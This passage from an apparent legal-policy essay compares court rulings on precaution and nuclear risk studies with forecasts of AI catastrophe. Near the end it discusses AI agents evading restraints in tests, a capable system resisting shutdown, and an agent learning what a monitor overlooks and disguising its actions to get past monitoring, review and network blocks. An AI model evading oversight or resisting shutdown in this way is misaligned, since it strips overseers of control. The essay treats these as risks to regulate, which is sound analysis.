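CERN's physicists wanted to run the collider, and their testimony that it was safe served that interest. AI executives' statements are harder to interpret, because some executives say their industry's products might cause human extinction while raising billions of dollars to build them.

Courts tend to trust statements that hurt the speaker's own interests, but a company's warning about its own AI may not hurt it much. A company that calls AI dangerously powerful is also telling investors that AI is powerful. It may hope for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or want to persuade the public that a careful company like itself should develop powerful AI first. None of this proves that the executives are insincere, and some of them voiced the same fears before they had much to sell.

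A judge should therefore ask what each person risks by making a statement. An executive risks little by remarking that AI might one day be catastrophic, so the remark is weak evidence of the odds. An engineer's internal report that the company's own model broke out of a test environment deserves much more weight, because it could delay a product and invite a lawsuit. A company's assurance that its next model is safe most resembles CERN's position, and a court should want outsiders to check it.

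Witnesses for the plaintiffs need the same scrutiny. Advocacy groups raise money by warning about AI, and some academics have built their reputations on such warnings. Superforecasters have less at stake, so they resemble the disinterested experts whom CERN's critics wanted. But in AI, as in particle physics, the most disinterested people may also know the least about the subject. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the specialists did.

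Johnson's question about revised arguments also applies to people who say that dangerous AI is still far off. The 1999 assurance that colliders were too weak to make black holes lasted two years. Forecasters have repeatedly had to move up their dates for when AI will be able to do particular things, so a company that argues its systems are too weak to cause harm should have to say how soon that could change. People who predict catastrophe should also have to explain their revisions, including whether they switched to a new scenario whenever events contradicted the old one.

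The proposal to examine the forecasters may suit AI better than it suited the collider. Giddings and Mangano published their calculations, so a lawsuit could have revealed little beyond what physicists privately thought of the calculations. AI companies hold test results, incident logs and staff warnings that outsiders have never seen. A judge who ordered a company to produce these records so the court could examine its forecasters would also get some of the best available evidence about the danger.

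## Pfizer v. Council and the precautionary principle in court

In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council*, a company wanted judges to undo a ban that governments had imposed because of a forecast, whereas the plaintiffs in the collider cases wanted judges to stop a project because of one. On 17 December 1998 the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, banned four antibiotics from animal feed. Farmers had added low doses for years because the animals grew faster on less food. Doctors treated people with these drugs or their close relatives. The ministers feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to human infections, though nobody had proved that this was happening.

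The ministers relied on the precautionary principle, which underpins EU environmental law. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) notes that the EU has extended it to public health and consumer safety. Under the version in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. A stronger version obliges the state to act, and the strongest requires those who create a risk to prove that their activity is safe. EU judges mostly use the principle to decide whether an authority was allowed to act, but have sometimes used it against an authority that was too lenient.

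### The forecast and the committee that doubted it

Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four antibiotics. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that Denmark had already banned it from feed on the advice of its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory forecast that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and related drugs, the resistance would reach bacteria in people, and doctors would lose a treatment. It conceded that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use this family of drugs, but warned that they might come to need it.

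In July 1998, the EU's own Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It wanted figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people before anyone attempted a full risk assessment. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of such a transfer, but the committee replied only that the study contained nothing new.

The ministers banned virginiamycin anyway, with scientific support from elsewhere. The World Health Organization and other specialist bodies had recommended in 1997 and 1998 that farmers stop using such drugs to promote growth, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Pfizer sued, arguing that the ministers had acted out of political expediency and were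 pursuing an impossible "zero risk". European Voice (1999) reported that the industry stood to lose about €180 million a year in revenue.

### What the judges required

The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, ruled against Pfizer on 11 September 2002. The judges held that an authority need not wait for people to fall ill, or for conclusive proof that they will. But it may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, or "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The available data must provide adequate evidence that the risk exists, even if they do not prove it.

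In the Benzene case, three American justices wanted the agency to be more than 50% sure that the chance of harm was high enough to count as significant. In Pfizer, the European judges let the political authority choose that level, taking account of how severe and how reversible the harm would be. They set no percentage for how sure the authority must be that the chance of harm exceeds the level, and instead imposed duties on how it reaches its decision.

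The authority must first obtain a scientific risk assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow, from experts whose work is excellent, independent and transparent. It can act despite gaps in the data, but it still needs this assessment. It can also reject its experts' conclusion. The judges pointed out that the committee's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate. If the authority departs from their opinion, it must give reasons that are at least as scientifically rigorous as that opinion.

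The committee's one-line dismissal of the rat study did not count as a scientific opinion because it contained no reasons. Normally the ministers would have had to obtain a proper opinion on the study before acting. The judges excused them because the committee's earlier report, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had informed them well enough. American judges apply a similar rule when they refuse to accept an expert's conclusion without reasons, but the European judges applied it to a reassuring expert.

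Pfizer also argued that even if resistance spread, little harm would follow. It said that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics were on the way, and that the resistant bacteria caused infections only in patients with weak immune systems. The judges replied that resistance is practically irreversible, that doctors need several antibiotics to choose from, and that protecting very vulnerable patients is a legitimate aim. They cited three studies that linked antibiotics in feed to resistance in people, and they found no "manifest error" in how the ministers had read those studies.

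The last requirement was proportionality, meaning that a measure must suit its aim and not impose burdens far greater than that aim justifies. The judges thought farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, though it would cost more. The ministers had also presented the ban as an interim measure they could reconsider after more research.

Segnana approves of the ruling because scientists have no special authority to decide which risks a society should accept. That is a good reason to let politicians choose *s*, but a weaker defence of what happened in this case, because the committee and the ministers also disagreed about *r*, which is a scientific question. Judges who look only for manifest errors will seldom catch a politician's misreading of the science, so the duty to give reasons is an important check on such mistakes.

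The Court of First Instance applied that duty even more loosely in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day. The committee had never given an opinion on Alpharma's drug, bacitracin zinc, but the court let the Council rely on what scientists knew about similar antibiotics.

### Whether the forecast was right

Frank Aarestrup and colleagues, who monitored Danish farms, reported in 2001 that the share of a common chicken gut bacterium that resisted virginiamycin fell from 66% in 1997 to 34% in 2000, after Denmark banned the drug. This supports the first step of the forecast, that the drug in the feed was breeding resistance. It does not show how many human patients the ban protected, if any.

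Other regulators read the evidence differently. In April 2003 the Australian regulator, APVMA, proposed cancelling products whose only purpose was to make pigs and poultry grow faster or use feed more efficiently. The US regulator, FDA (2005), found that critical gaps in the data remained, did not revise its risk assessment and continued to monitor the research. American farmers could use virginiamycin to promote growth until 2017. These regulators had access to much the same studies, so they disagreed largely about what to do while the gaps remained.

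### From mad cow disease to pesticides

The judges in Pfizer built on an earlier ruling about BSE, or "mad cow disease". In March 1996 British government advisers announced that ten people with a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, had most likely caught it from cattle with BSE. A week later the European Commission, the EU's executive, banned exports of British beef. British farmers challenged the ban, and in 1998 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld it in case C-157/96. The court held that EU institutions may protect people without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent.

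In 2000 the epidemiologist Azra Ghani and colleagues estimated that the disease would eventually cause between 63 and 136,000 cases in Britain. It has killed 178 people there. That range was too wide for a sensible cost-benefit calculation, but ten patients and a plausible route of infection were enough to justify the ban without one.

Bayer's lawsuit over neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, tested how little evidence the European Commission needs to review an existing approval. In 2013 the Commission restricted three of them because of the danger to bees, banning their use on maize, rapeseed and some spring cereals, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021). Bayer lost in the General Court's *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) dismissed its appeal. A Bayer spokesperson complained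 that the Commission now had "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, even without new data.

That complaint is partly fair, since the Commission can reopen an approval quite easily. But it still needs a risk assessment before it restricts a product, and it can lose in court. On the day Bayer lost at first instance, the same court annulled restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF, because the Commission had not examined the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing.

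On 18 December 2025, the EU's highest court applied the duty to give reasons against a regulator that had been too permissive. The Commission had renewed its approval of the insecticide cypermethrin in 2021, although its scientific agency, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), had found no safe use under realistic conditions. PAN Europe, the campaign group that brought the case, describes it in *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*. The Commission had relied on precautions that EFSA had never validated, including a 99% cut in spray drifting off the field. PAN Europe writes in *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026) that the lower court had failed to check whether such measures were realistic.

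PAN Europe won the case and has an interest in reading it broadly, but the result fits Pfizer well. An authority may overrule its scientists in either direction if it has scientific reasons of its own. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* accordingly treats precaution as a limit on the institutions' discretion as well as a ground for using it. If the EU required developers to get approval for advanced AI models, an official could not safely overrule a scientific agency's warning by citing a filter that supposedly blocks 99% of dangerous requests unless someone had tested the filter.

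The General Court had also ruled in November 2025 that the Commission may not extend pesticide approvals automatically while reviews drag on, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025) explains. One of the cases concerned a fungicide whose approval the Commission had extended seven times. One of the claimants in another case, a challenge to the 2023 renewal of approval for the weedkiller glyphosate, reports in Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate* (2026) that it was still undecided on 30 October 2026.

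### Hormones in beef and a phone mast in Sydney

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are less favourable to precaution. The EU had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban as an unlawful trade barrier. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a food safety measure must rest on a risk assessment. Such an assessment could not rest on the "theoretical uncertainty" that always remains because science can never prove a substance harmless. But a government may act in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from "qualified and respected sources", and it does not have to show that the risk reaches any minimum size.

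The EU relied on an estimate by the scientist George Lucier. He estimated that about 110,000 of every million women in America and Europe would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from hormone-treated cattle. The Appellate Body ruled against the EU. It found the estimate insufficient because Lucier did not claim to have derived it from studies of hormone residues in such meat. The studies that did examine residues had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly.

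Lucier's estimate resembles many experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe. It was precise and came from a respected specialist, but he could not point to research on the particular danger. Under *EC–Hormones*, a government could rely on a minority of AI researchers if they had studied the particular risk. A survey showing that many researchers are worried would help much less.

An Australian judge adopted a version of the precautionary principle that looks far stronger. In *Telstra v. Hornsby* (2006), a telephone company wanted to put up a mobile phone mast in a Sydney suburb, and the local council refused permission after residents objected to the radiation. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, held that the principle applies if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about it.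 The decision-maker must then assume that the threat is real, and the developer must show that it is absent or negligible.

Telstra still won because Preston required scientific evidence of the threat before the burden could shift, and the mast's emissions were far below the national safety limit. The residents' sincere fear did not amount to evidence. Even when the burden does shift, the decision-maker must weigh the assumed threat against other considerations and choose a proportionate response. The shift matters most when there is respectable evidence on both sides, because the developer then loses by default on whether the threat exists.

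All three approaches exclude guesswork and differ mainly in what happens once a warning has some scientific support. The WTO looks for research on the specific risk, the EU lets politicians decide, provided they give good reasons, and New South Wales makes the developer answer the warning.

### Two AI forecasts under the EU test

Suppose an EU authority wants to restrict advanced AI models because they could help someone build a biological weapon. It could cite a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match such a team before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts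 thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

The weak step is inferring from a model's good answers that it would help someone make a working virus. In a trial that the research group Active Site reported in 2026, 153 novices attempted the laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. A developer would compare this result to the nutrition committee's opinion in Pfizer, and the authority would have to give scientific reasons for not following it. The authority could reply that so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI help. The models also dated from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

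That should be enough, because the authority would have measurements for the first step, disputed evidence for the second, and long experience of what happens once an epidemic starts. The ministers in Pfizer had roughly the same mix of evidence. The harm would also be hard to reverse, since nobody can recall a virus. A rule requiring developers to test and filter their models would probably be proportionate, but a ban on all AI tools for biology would be much harder to defend because it would also stop vaccine research.

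The second forecast is that humans will lose control of advanced AI and die out. Its supporters argue that a very capable system with the wrong goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal while off, and would take resources that people need to live. This account is more coherent than the one in the German collider complaint, but the EU test also requires data. The table compares the evidence for each step with the evidence in Pfizer.

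| | Start of the danger | Spread | Final harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic in feed | Resistant bacteria in animals: observed | Resistance reaches people: some studies | Treatments fail: inferred from other drugs |
| Biological weapon | AI gives expert-level advice: measured | A novice makes a virus with it: disputed | Epidemic: known from past outbreaks |
| Extinction | AI agents evade restraints: observed in tests | They defeat lasting human efforts to stop them: mainly argument | Everyone dies: argument and analogy |

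I would put the line between uncertain and hypothetical risk inside the third row.

 

A court applying Pfizer could accept a serious loss of control over AI as an uncertain risk, because tests already show part of how it would happen. It would probably treat human extinction as hypothetical for now. The ministers in Pfizer also had to infer the final harm, but doctors had often seen what happens when an antibiotic stops working. Nobody has seen an AI system overcome a determined effort to shut it down, let alone kill a whole population.

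Under Pfizer, severity can lower *s*, so an authority may treat even a tiny chance of extinction as unacceptable. But the authority still needs data showing that the chance is real, however terrible extinction would be. Surveys of AI researchers do not supply those data, because they record conclusions and mostly leave out the reasons. Experiments could. For example, researchers might find that more capable agents keep running longer on outside computers while skilled defenders try to remove them. Such a result would give the second step support from data instead of argument alone.

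Many measures can be justified without the extinction forecast. An authority could cite smaller losses of control as grounds for requiring secure test environments, reliable shutdown procedures and incident reports, and the EU AI Act already contains some duties of this kind. But a halt to all frontier development would impose such a heavy burden that the authority would probably have to rely on the risk of extinction, for which its evidence is weakest, to show that the halt was proportionate.

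### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option. They forbid taking serious unproven risks, but regulation and inaction both create such risks. He thinks people fail to notice this because they concentrate on vivid or unfamiliar dangers and overlook the rest.

The EU cases show that precautionary restrictions can create risks of their own. After the restrictions on neonicotinoids, some rapeseed growers sprayed more pyrethroids, a group of insecticides that includes cypermethrin, which is also highly toxic to bees. When Danish farmers stopped using antibiotics for growth, more of their piglets needed treatment for diarrhoea. The Danish change was still clearly worthwhile, because a World Health Organization review found that total antibiotic use in the country's livestock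 had fallen by more than half from its peak. Reaching that conclusion required weighing the harms of the change against its benefits.

One reply is to limit the principle to catastrophes. Sunstein himself accepts a version for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider the drawbacks of the precautions. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed stricter conditions. He argued that people should follow maximin, the worst-case rule that Tokson recommends, only if they have no reliable probabilities, face an unacceptable outcome that is realistically possible, and care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. The last condition is hard to meet for AI, because someone with an incurable disease may care very much about what advanced AI could discover.

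The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a more general answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that any usable version of the precautionary principle has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what to do about it. The remedy must also be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. A remedy is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the consistent remedy that costs least and has the fewest side effects.

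One version of the precautionary principle would require the state to prevent any activity that could, by a scientifically plausible route, kill more than 100,000 people. If this covers AI help with biological weapons, compulsory screening of DNA orders passes the consistency test, because screening could not plausibly kill 100,000 people. A permanent halt to advanced AI might fail it. If AI is likely to speed up the search for new drugs, a halt could plausibly cause that many deaths, so the same rule would forbid it.

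A supporter of the halt could apply the precautionary principle only to risks of extinction. Delayed medicines would not cause extinction, so the halt would again be consistent with the principle. But a standard of evidence loose enough to admit extinction through loss of control on argument alone would also admit arguments that a halt could lead to extinction, perhaps because humanity would lack the AI it needed to stop an engineered plague. A standard that excluded those arguments might exclude the original forecast too. Supporters of a halt therefore have to show that extinction from AI is considerably better supported than extinction from a halt. They may be able to, since researchers have at least observed AI agents evading their restraints.

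Steel's test does not require exact probabilities, which helps when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI. Where rough probabilities exist, The Regulatory Review's *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Precautionary Principle* suggests a simpler course: adjusting cost-benefit analysis for society's aversion to risk. That would suit the biological weapons forecast. If the experts are right that safeguards and screening would cut the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, these measures would prevent at least 1,100 expected deaths a year (0.011 × 100,000), before any extra weight is given to the horror of an epidemic.

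## Nuclear accidents and nuclear waste: regulating from calculated probabilities

Anyone who justifies a precaution by the deaths it would prevent needs a probability they can defend. American nuclear officials tried to calculate one for a disaster that had never happened. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to calculate the odds, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

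No commercial reactor of the kind Rasmussen was studying had ever melted its fuel, so there was no base rate. But there were records of how often pumps, valves and pipes failed and how often operators made mistakes, and engineers at NASA and the aircraft makers had developed a way to combine such records.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. One example in the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) is a loss of electric power to a reactor's emergency equipment. The equipment needs alternating current to run and direct current to switch it on. Losing either one disables the equipment, so analysts add the probabilities of the two losses, which is accurate enough when both are small. The alternating current comes from the public grid, with diesel generators as a backup. It is lost only if both sources fail, so analysts multiply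 their probabilities of failure.

Suppose the grid is down 2% of the time when the plant needs it, and the diesels fail to start 5% of the time. The chance of losing alternating current is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. If direct current fails one time in a thousand, the chance of losing power is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

An event tree works forwards from a first mishap. Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 even when it has power. There are three ways the accident can go:

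| After the pipe breaks | Chance per reactor per year | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Power stays on, cooling works | About 1 in 10,000 | Safe |
| Power stays on, cooling fails | About 1 in 1 million | Melts |
| Power fails | 1 in 5 million | Melts |

The chance of a meltdown is the sum of the last two rows, about 1.2 in a million per year. Analysts can calculate this figure even if no one has ever observed a meltdown.

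Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its diesel generators. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If one in ten of the pipe breaks in the example came from an earthquake that also knocked out the grid and the diesels, the chance of a meltdown would be about nine times higher. Rasmussen's team spent much of its time looking for common-cause failures, but nobody can prove that a tree includes them all.

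### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The NRC study put the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors running, that meant a one in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The study predicted that most meltdowns would kill nobody in the short term, and that an accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor doing so. It also said its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

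In 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside specialists, including critics and defenders of the study, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They could not tell whether the one in 20,000 estimate was too high or too low, but believed the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. The group's chairman, Harold Lewis, agreed in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right, but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

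The operating record was too short to confirm the calculated probabilities. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. With 95% confidence, that rules out only rates above about one meltdown per 100 reactor-years (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The study's figure was 200 times lower, so the remaining confidence had to come from the trees. Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that the trees could provide it.

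The calculation that annoyed the reviewers most was about control rods, which slide into a reactor to shut it down. The team had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about one time in 10,000, so if failures were independent, three rods would fail together one time in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If one rod failure in a hundred affected all the rods, the chance would be one in a million (10⁻⁶). The team took the geometric mean of the two, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶), and got one in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher, and the team had no evidence for preferring either kind.

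The reviewers accepted expert judgement for individual steps. They pointed out that betting odds at a racetrack are very accurate because the people who set them have seen many races. Engineers with long experience of a type of valve can likewise make a good guess at how often it sticks. The reviewers wanted much more caution about events nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. If the data allowed only an upper and a lower bound, they wanted analysts to give only those bounds.

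In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the power industry's research institute, EPRI, argued that the study had understated the risk by a factor of less than four at worst, and had more likely overstated it. The NRC nevertheless disavowed the study's executive summary, and its chairman sent Congress a new policy statement in January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979).

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity, and researchers have found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby.

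The NRC study had identified unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and the accident combined all three. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this finding.

The trees were therefore good at showing where the danger lay, but the accuracy of the study's meltdown estimate, one in 20,000 per reactor-year, is harder to judge. The reviewers cite a total of 659 reactor-years for similar reactors in America and abroad. The chance of a meltdown in that time was about 3% at the estimated rate and about 15% at the top of the study's error range. A single accident cannot refute either figure, but it makes the higher one more believable.

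The reviewers had also urged the NRC to analyse smaller incidents with the same trees, and it set up a programme to do so in 1979. For each incident, analysts estimate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The analysts put the chance of core damage at about six in 1,000 for the year, far higher than for a plant in good order. Regulators can use these estimates to compare precursor events without waiting for a meltdown.

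### Recording how seismologists disagree

Reactor analysts also need to know how often strong earthquakes will shake a plant. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so analysts have to rely heavily on judgement there. In the 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI each consulted panels of experts, and their average estimates were very different. One expert's unusual model of ground shaking greatly raised Livermore's average.

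The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, to resolve this. It concluded in 1997 that much of the difference came from how the two groups had run their studies. In its most demanding procedure, all the experts receive the same data and meet in workshops. Some argue for a particular model, while others, called evaluators, must assess every serious model, including ones they dislike, and explain how much weight each deserves. Outside reviewers watch from the start. The aim is to represent the centre and the full range of what informed specialists would think if they had studied the same evidence. Unlike Cooke's method, SSHAC does not score experts on test questions.

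Suppose the evaluators give 60% weight to a model in which damaging shaking comes once in 10,000 years, and 40% to one in which it comes once in 1,000. The weighted average is 0.00046 a year, and the second model supplies 87% of it. A regulator who sees the full record, rather than only the average, knows which model to investigate, and a court can see why the evaluators gave it 40%.

This would be better than choosing between 3% and 0.38% as the probability of extinction from AI. The evaluators would have to write down, for example, what they think happens after an AI system escapes, and how much each account contributes to the total. But an AI panel would have less evidence for its weights than seismologists, who agree on what an earthquake is and share long records of small ones. The organisers could also change the result by choosing whom to count as informed.

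### Waste that must stay buried

Nuclear waste remains dangerous for so long that nobody who makes a forecast about it will live to see that forecast tested. In the 1970s the NRC told its licensing boards to assume that a sealed waste repository would never leak, though no such repository existed. An environmental group challenged the assumption, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983).

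The NRC had admitted that water might get in after an earth movement, a meteor strike or human digging, and had called the evidence for finding a good site "tentative but favorable". It used the assumption only to license individual reactors, not to choose a site. Elsewhere in the same table of estimates, it had been deliberately pessimistic, assuming that all the radioactive gas in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* quotes the passage that later courts have relied on most, which says that when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", a court "must generally be at its most deferential." The ruling outlasted the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to stop deferring to agencies on what statutes mean, because it concerns scientific predictions.

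An agency could rely on this case whether it regulated AI because of a disputed forecast or considered the same forecast and decided to do nothing, provided it was as open about its doubts as the NRC had been.

Courts' deference to an agency has limits when Congress has said whose science the agency must follow. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its safety standard for a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy found no scientific reason to end the standard at 10,000 years. It thought that radiation doses might peak much later and that scientists could assess the rock for about a million years. The EPA chose 10,000 years anyway, because it considered later predictions too uncertain to regulate by. In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), a federal appeals court threw out that cutoff. The EPA then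 added a second, looser limit on doses out to a million years, but the government abandoned the project before anyone had to prove that the site met it.

The Academy's confidence in a million-year forecast applied mainly to geology. It saw no scientific basis for predicting how people would live, or how likely they were to drill into the waste by mistake, and recommended that regulators assume a way of life and a standard drilling accident. Forecasts of AI catastrophe, even by 2040, depend heavily on how companies, governments and AI systems will behave, so they are closer to the part the Academy declined to predict.

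### A risk without a number

The NRC lost in court when it cited the lack of a probability as a reason not to study a risk. In December 2001 a power company asked to store spent fuel in up to 140 casks at Diablo Canyon in California. Local campaigners wanted the environmental review to cover terrorism. The appeals court's opinion in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2006) lists four reasons the NRC gave for refusing: an attack was too remote from its licensing decision, nobody could determine the risk, the law did not require a worst-case analysis, and a public review was the wrong place for security secrets.

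The Ninth Circuit rejected all four arguments. It reasoned that an agency can study how attackers might strike, where a site is vulnerable and what damage would follow, even if it doesn't know the odds of an attack. The judges also found it hard to see how the NRC could call terrorism too speculative while conducting a full review of its security because of terrorism. According to the Justice Department's *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, the company asked the Supreme Court whether agencies must consider a risk they cannot meaningfully quantify. The Court declined to hear the case.

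The campaigners' victory was limited. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment, and the same court upheld it (Thomas, 2011, in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found that the Navy had satisfied the rule for a development in San Diego by considering the relevant factors. Another federal appeals court disagreed with the rule in 2009 and did not require the NRC to consider an air attack on a New Jersey reactor, because it thought the link between renewing a licence and a terrorist's crime was too weak (Legal Planet, *NEPA and terrorism*, 2009). An AI developer could make the same argument about criminals who misuse its model.

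For decades a government-wide regulation also set out how agencies should handle unlikely catastrophes. A 1978 version required them to describe the worst case when important information was missing. In 1986 the White House Council on Environmental Quality replaced it with a narrower rule. Agencies had to consider catastrophic effects even if the probability was low, provided that the analysis had the support of "credible scientific evidence", was not "pure conjecture" and stayed within "the rule of reason", roughly meaning that it was useful for the decision. An analysis of loss of control over AI could probably have met these conditions, at least for the steps that researchers have tested.

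The Council removed all its environmental-review regulations in April 2025, following an order from President Trump, and made the removal final in January 2026. The statute still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but no Council rule now defines these to include improbable catastrophes. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a review should cover. *Mothers for Peace* survives the repeal because it interpreted the statute, but an agency that left a remote disaster out of its review today would have a better chance of winning in court.

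### Kalkar and the risk that remains

In 1978, Germany's constitutional court upheld a law allowing a new type of reactor, a fast breeder at Kalkar, even though nobody could rule out a disaster. The judges reasoned that demanding absolute safety would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any use of technology. The state had to require the best possible protection against danger according to current science, and citizens had to bear the residual risk, as the court repeated in the collider case.

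Two other parts of the decision are stricter. If scientific knowledge shows that a precaution is necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, the authorities must refuse the licence. Under a similar law, an AI developer could not excuse the lack of a reliable shutdown method by saying that nobody has invented one. Lawmakers may also have to reconsider their approval if events undermine the assumptions behind it. Germany never had to test its judgement on the breeder, because the builders finished the plant but never loaded it with fuel.

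### Drawing the tree for an AI system

An AI developer could draw a fault tree for an AI system's escape. Suppose a monitoring program misses one dangerous action in 100, a human reviewer misses one in ten of those that get through, and a network block fails one time in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that a dangerous action gets past all three. That might be a fair estimate if the safeguards were mechanical parts, such as a valve and a pump, that failed independently.

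For a capable AI agent it would probably be far too low. Unlike a pump, an agent can adapt to safeguards. It might try thousands of times, learn what the monitor overlooks and disguise its actions so that the reviewer overlooks them too. Sabotage is therefore a better comparison than equipment failure, but the NRC team left it out of its calculations because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability. The approach in *Mothers for Peace* is more useful here, because regulators can work out the possible routes and the damage even if nobody can estimate how likely an attempt is.

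Reactor analysts also knew that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, and roughly at what temperature, so they could list the ways that could happen. AI researchers have no similar account of what has to happen inside a model before it becomes dangerous. Reactor designs also changed slowly. Rasmussen's team examined two reactors and applied the results to 100. The reviewers thought this added uncertainty that the study had not estimated, and the team warned against extending the results by more than about five years. AI developers replace their models within months, so an error rate measured on one model may be out of date by the time a regulator reads it.

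A regulator could still require the tree. It would show which safeguards share a weakness, as when the monitor is a copy of the model it watches. Reports of real escapes would show which branches had already failed, and inspectors could check how many safeguards remained each time, as the NRC does after a near miss. For each branch, the developer should give a measured failure rate if it has one or a bound if it doesn't, and leave the branch blank if it has neither.

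## Climate projections and the endangerment finding

US air pollution law lets a regulator act on a forecast even when no one can quantify every step. The rule comes from a legal dispute over lead in gasoline. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut lead to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to limit any additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Ethyl Corporation and other companies that made or used lead additives sued, arguing that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

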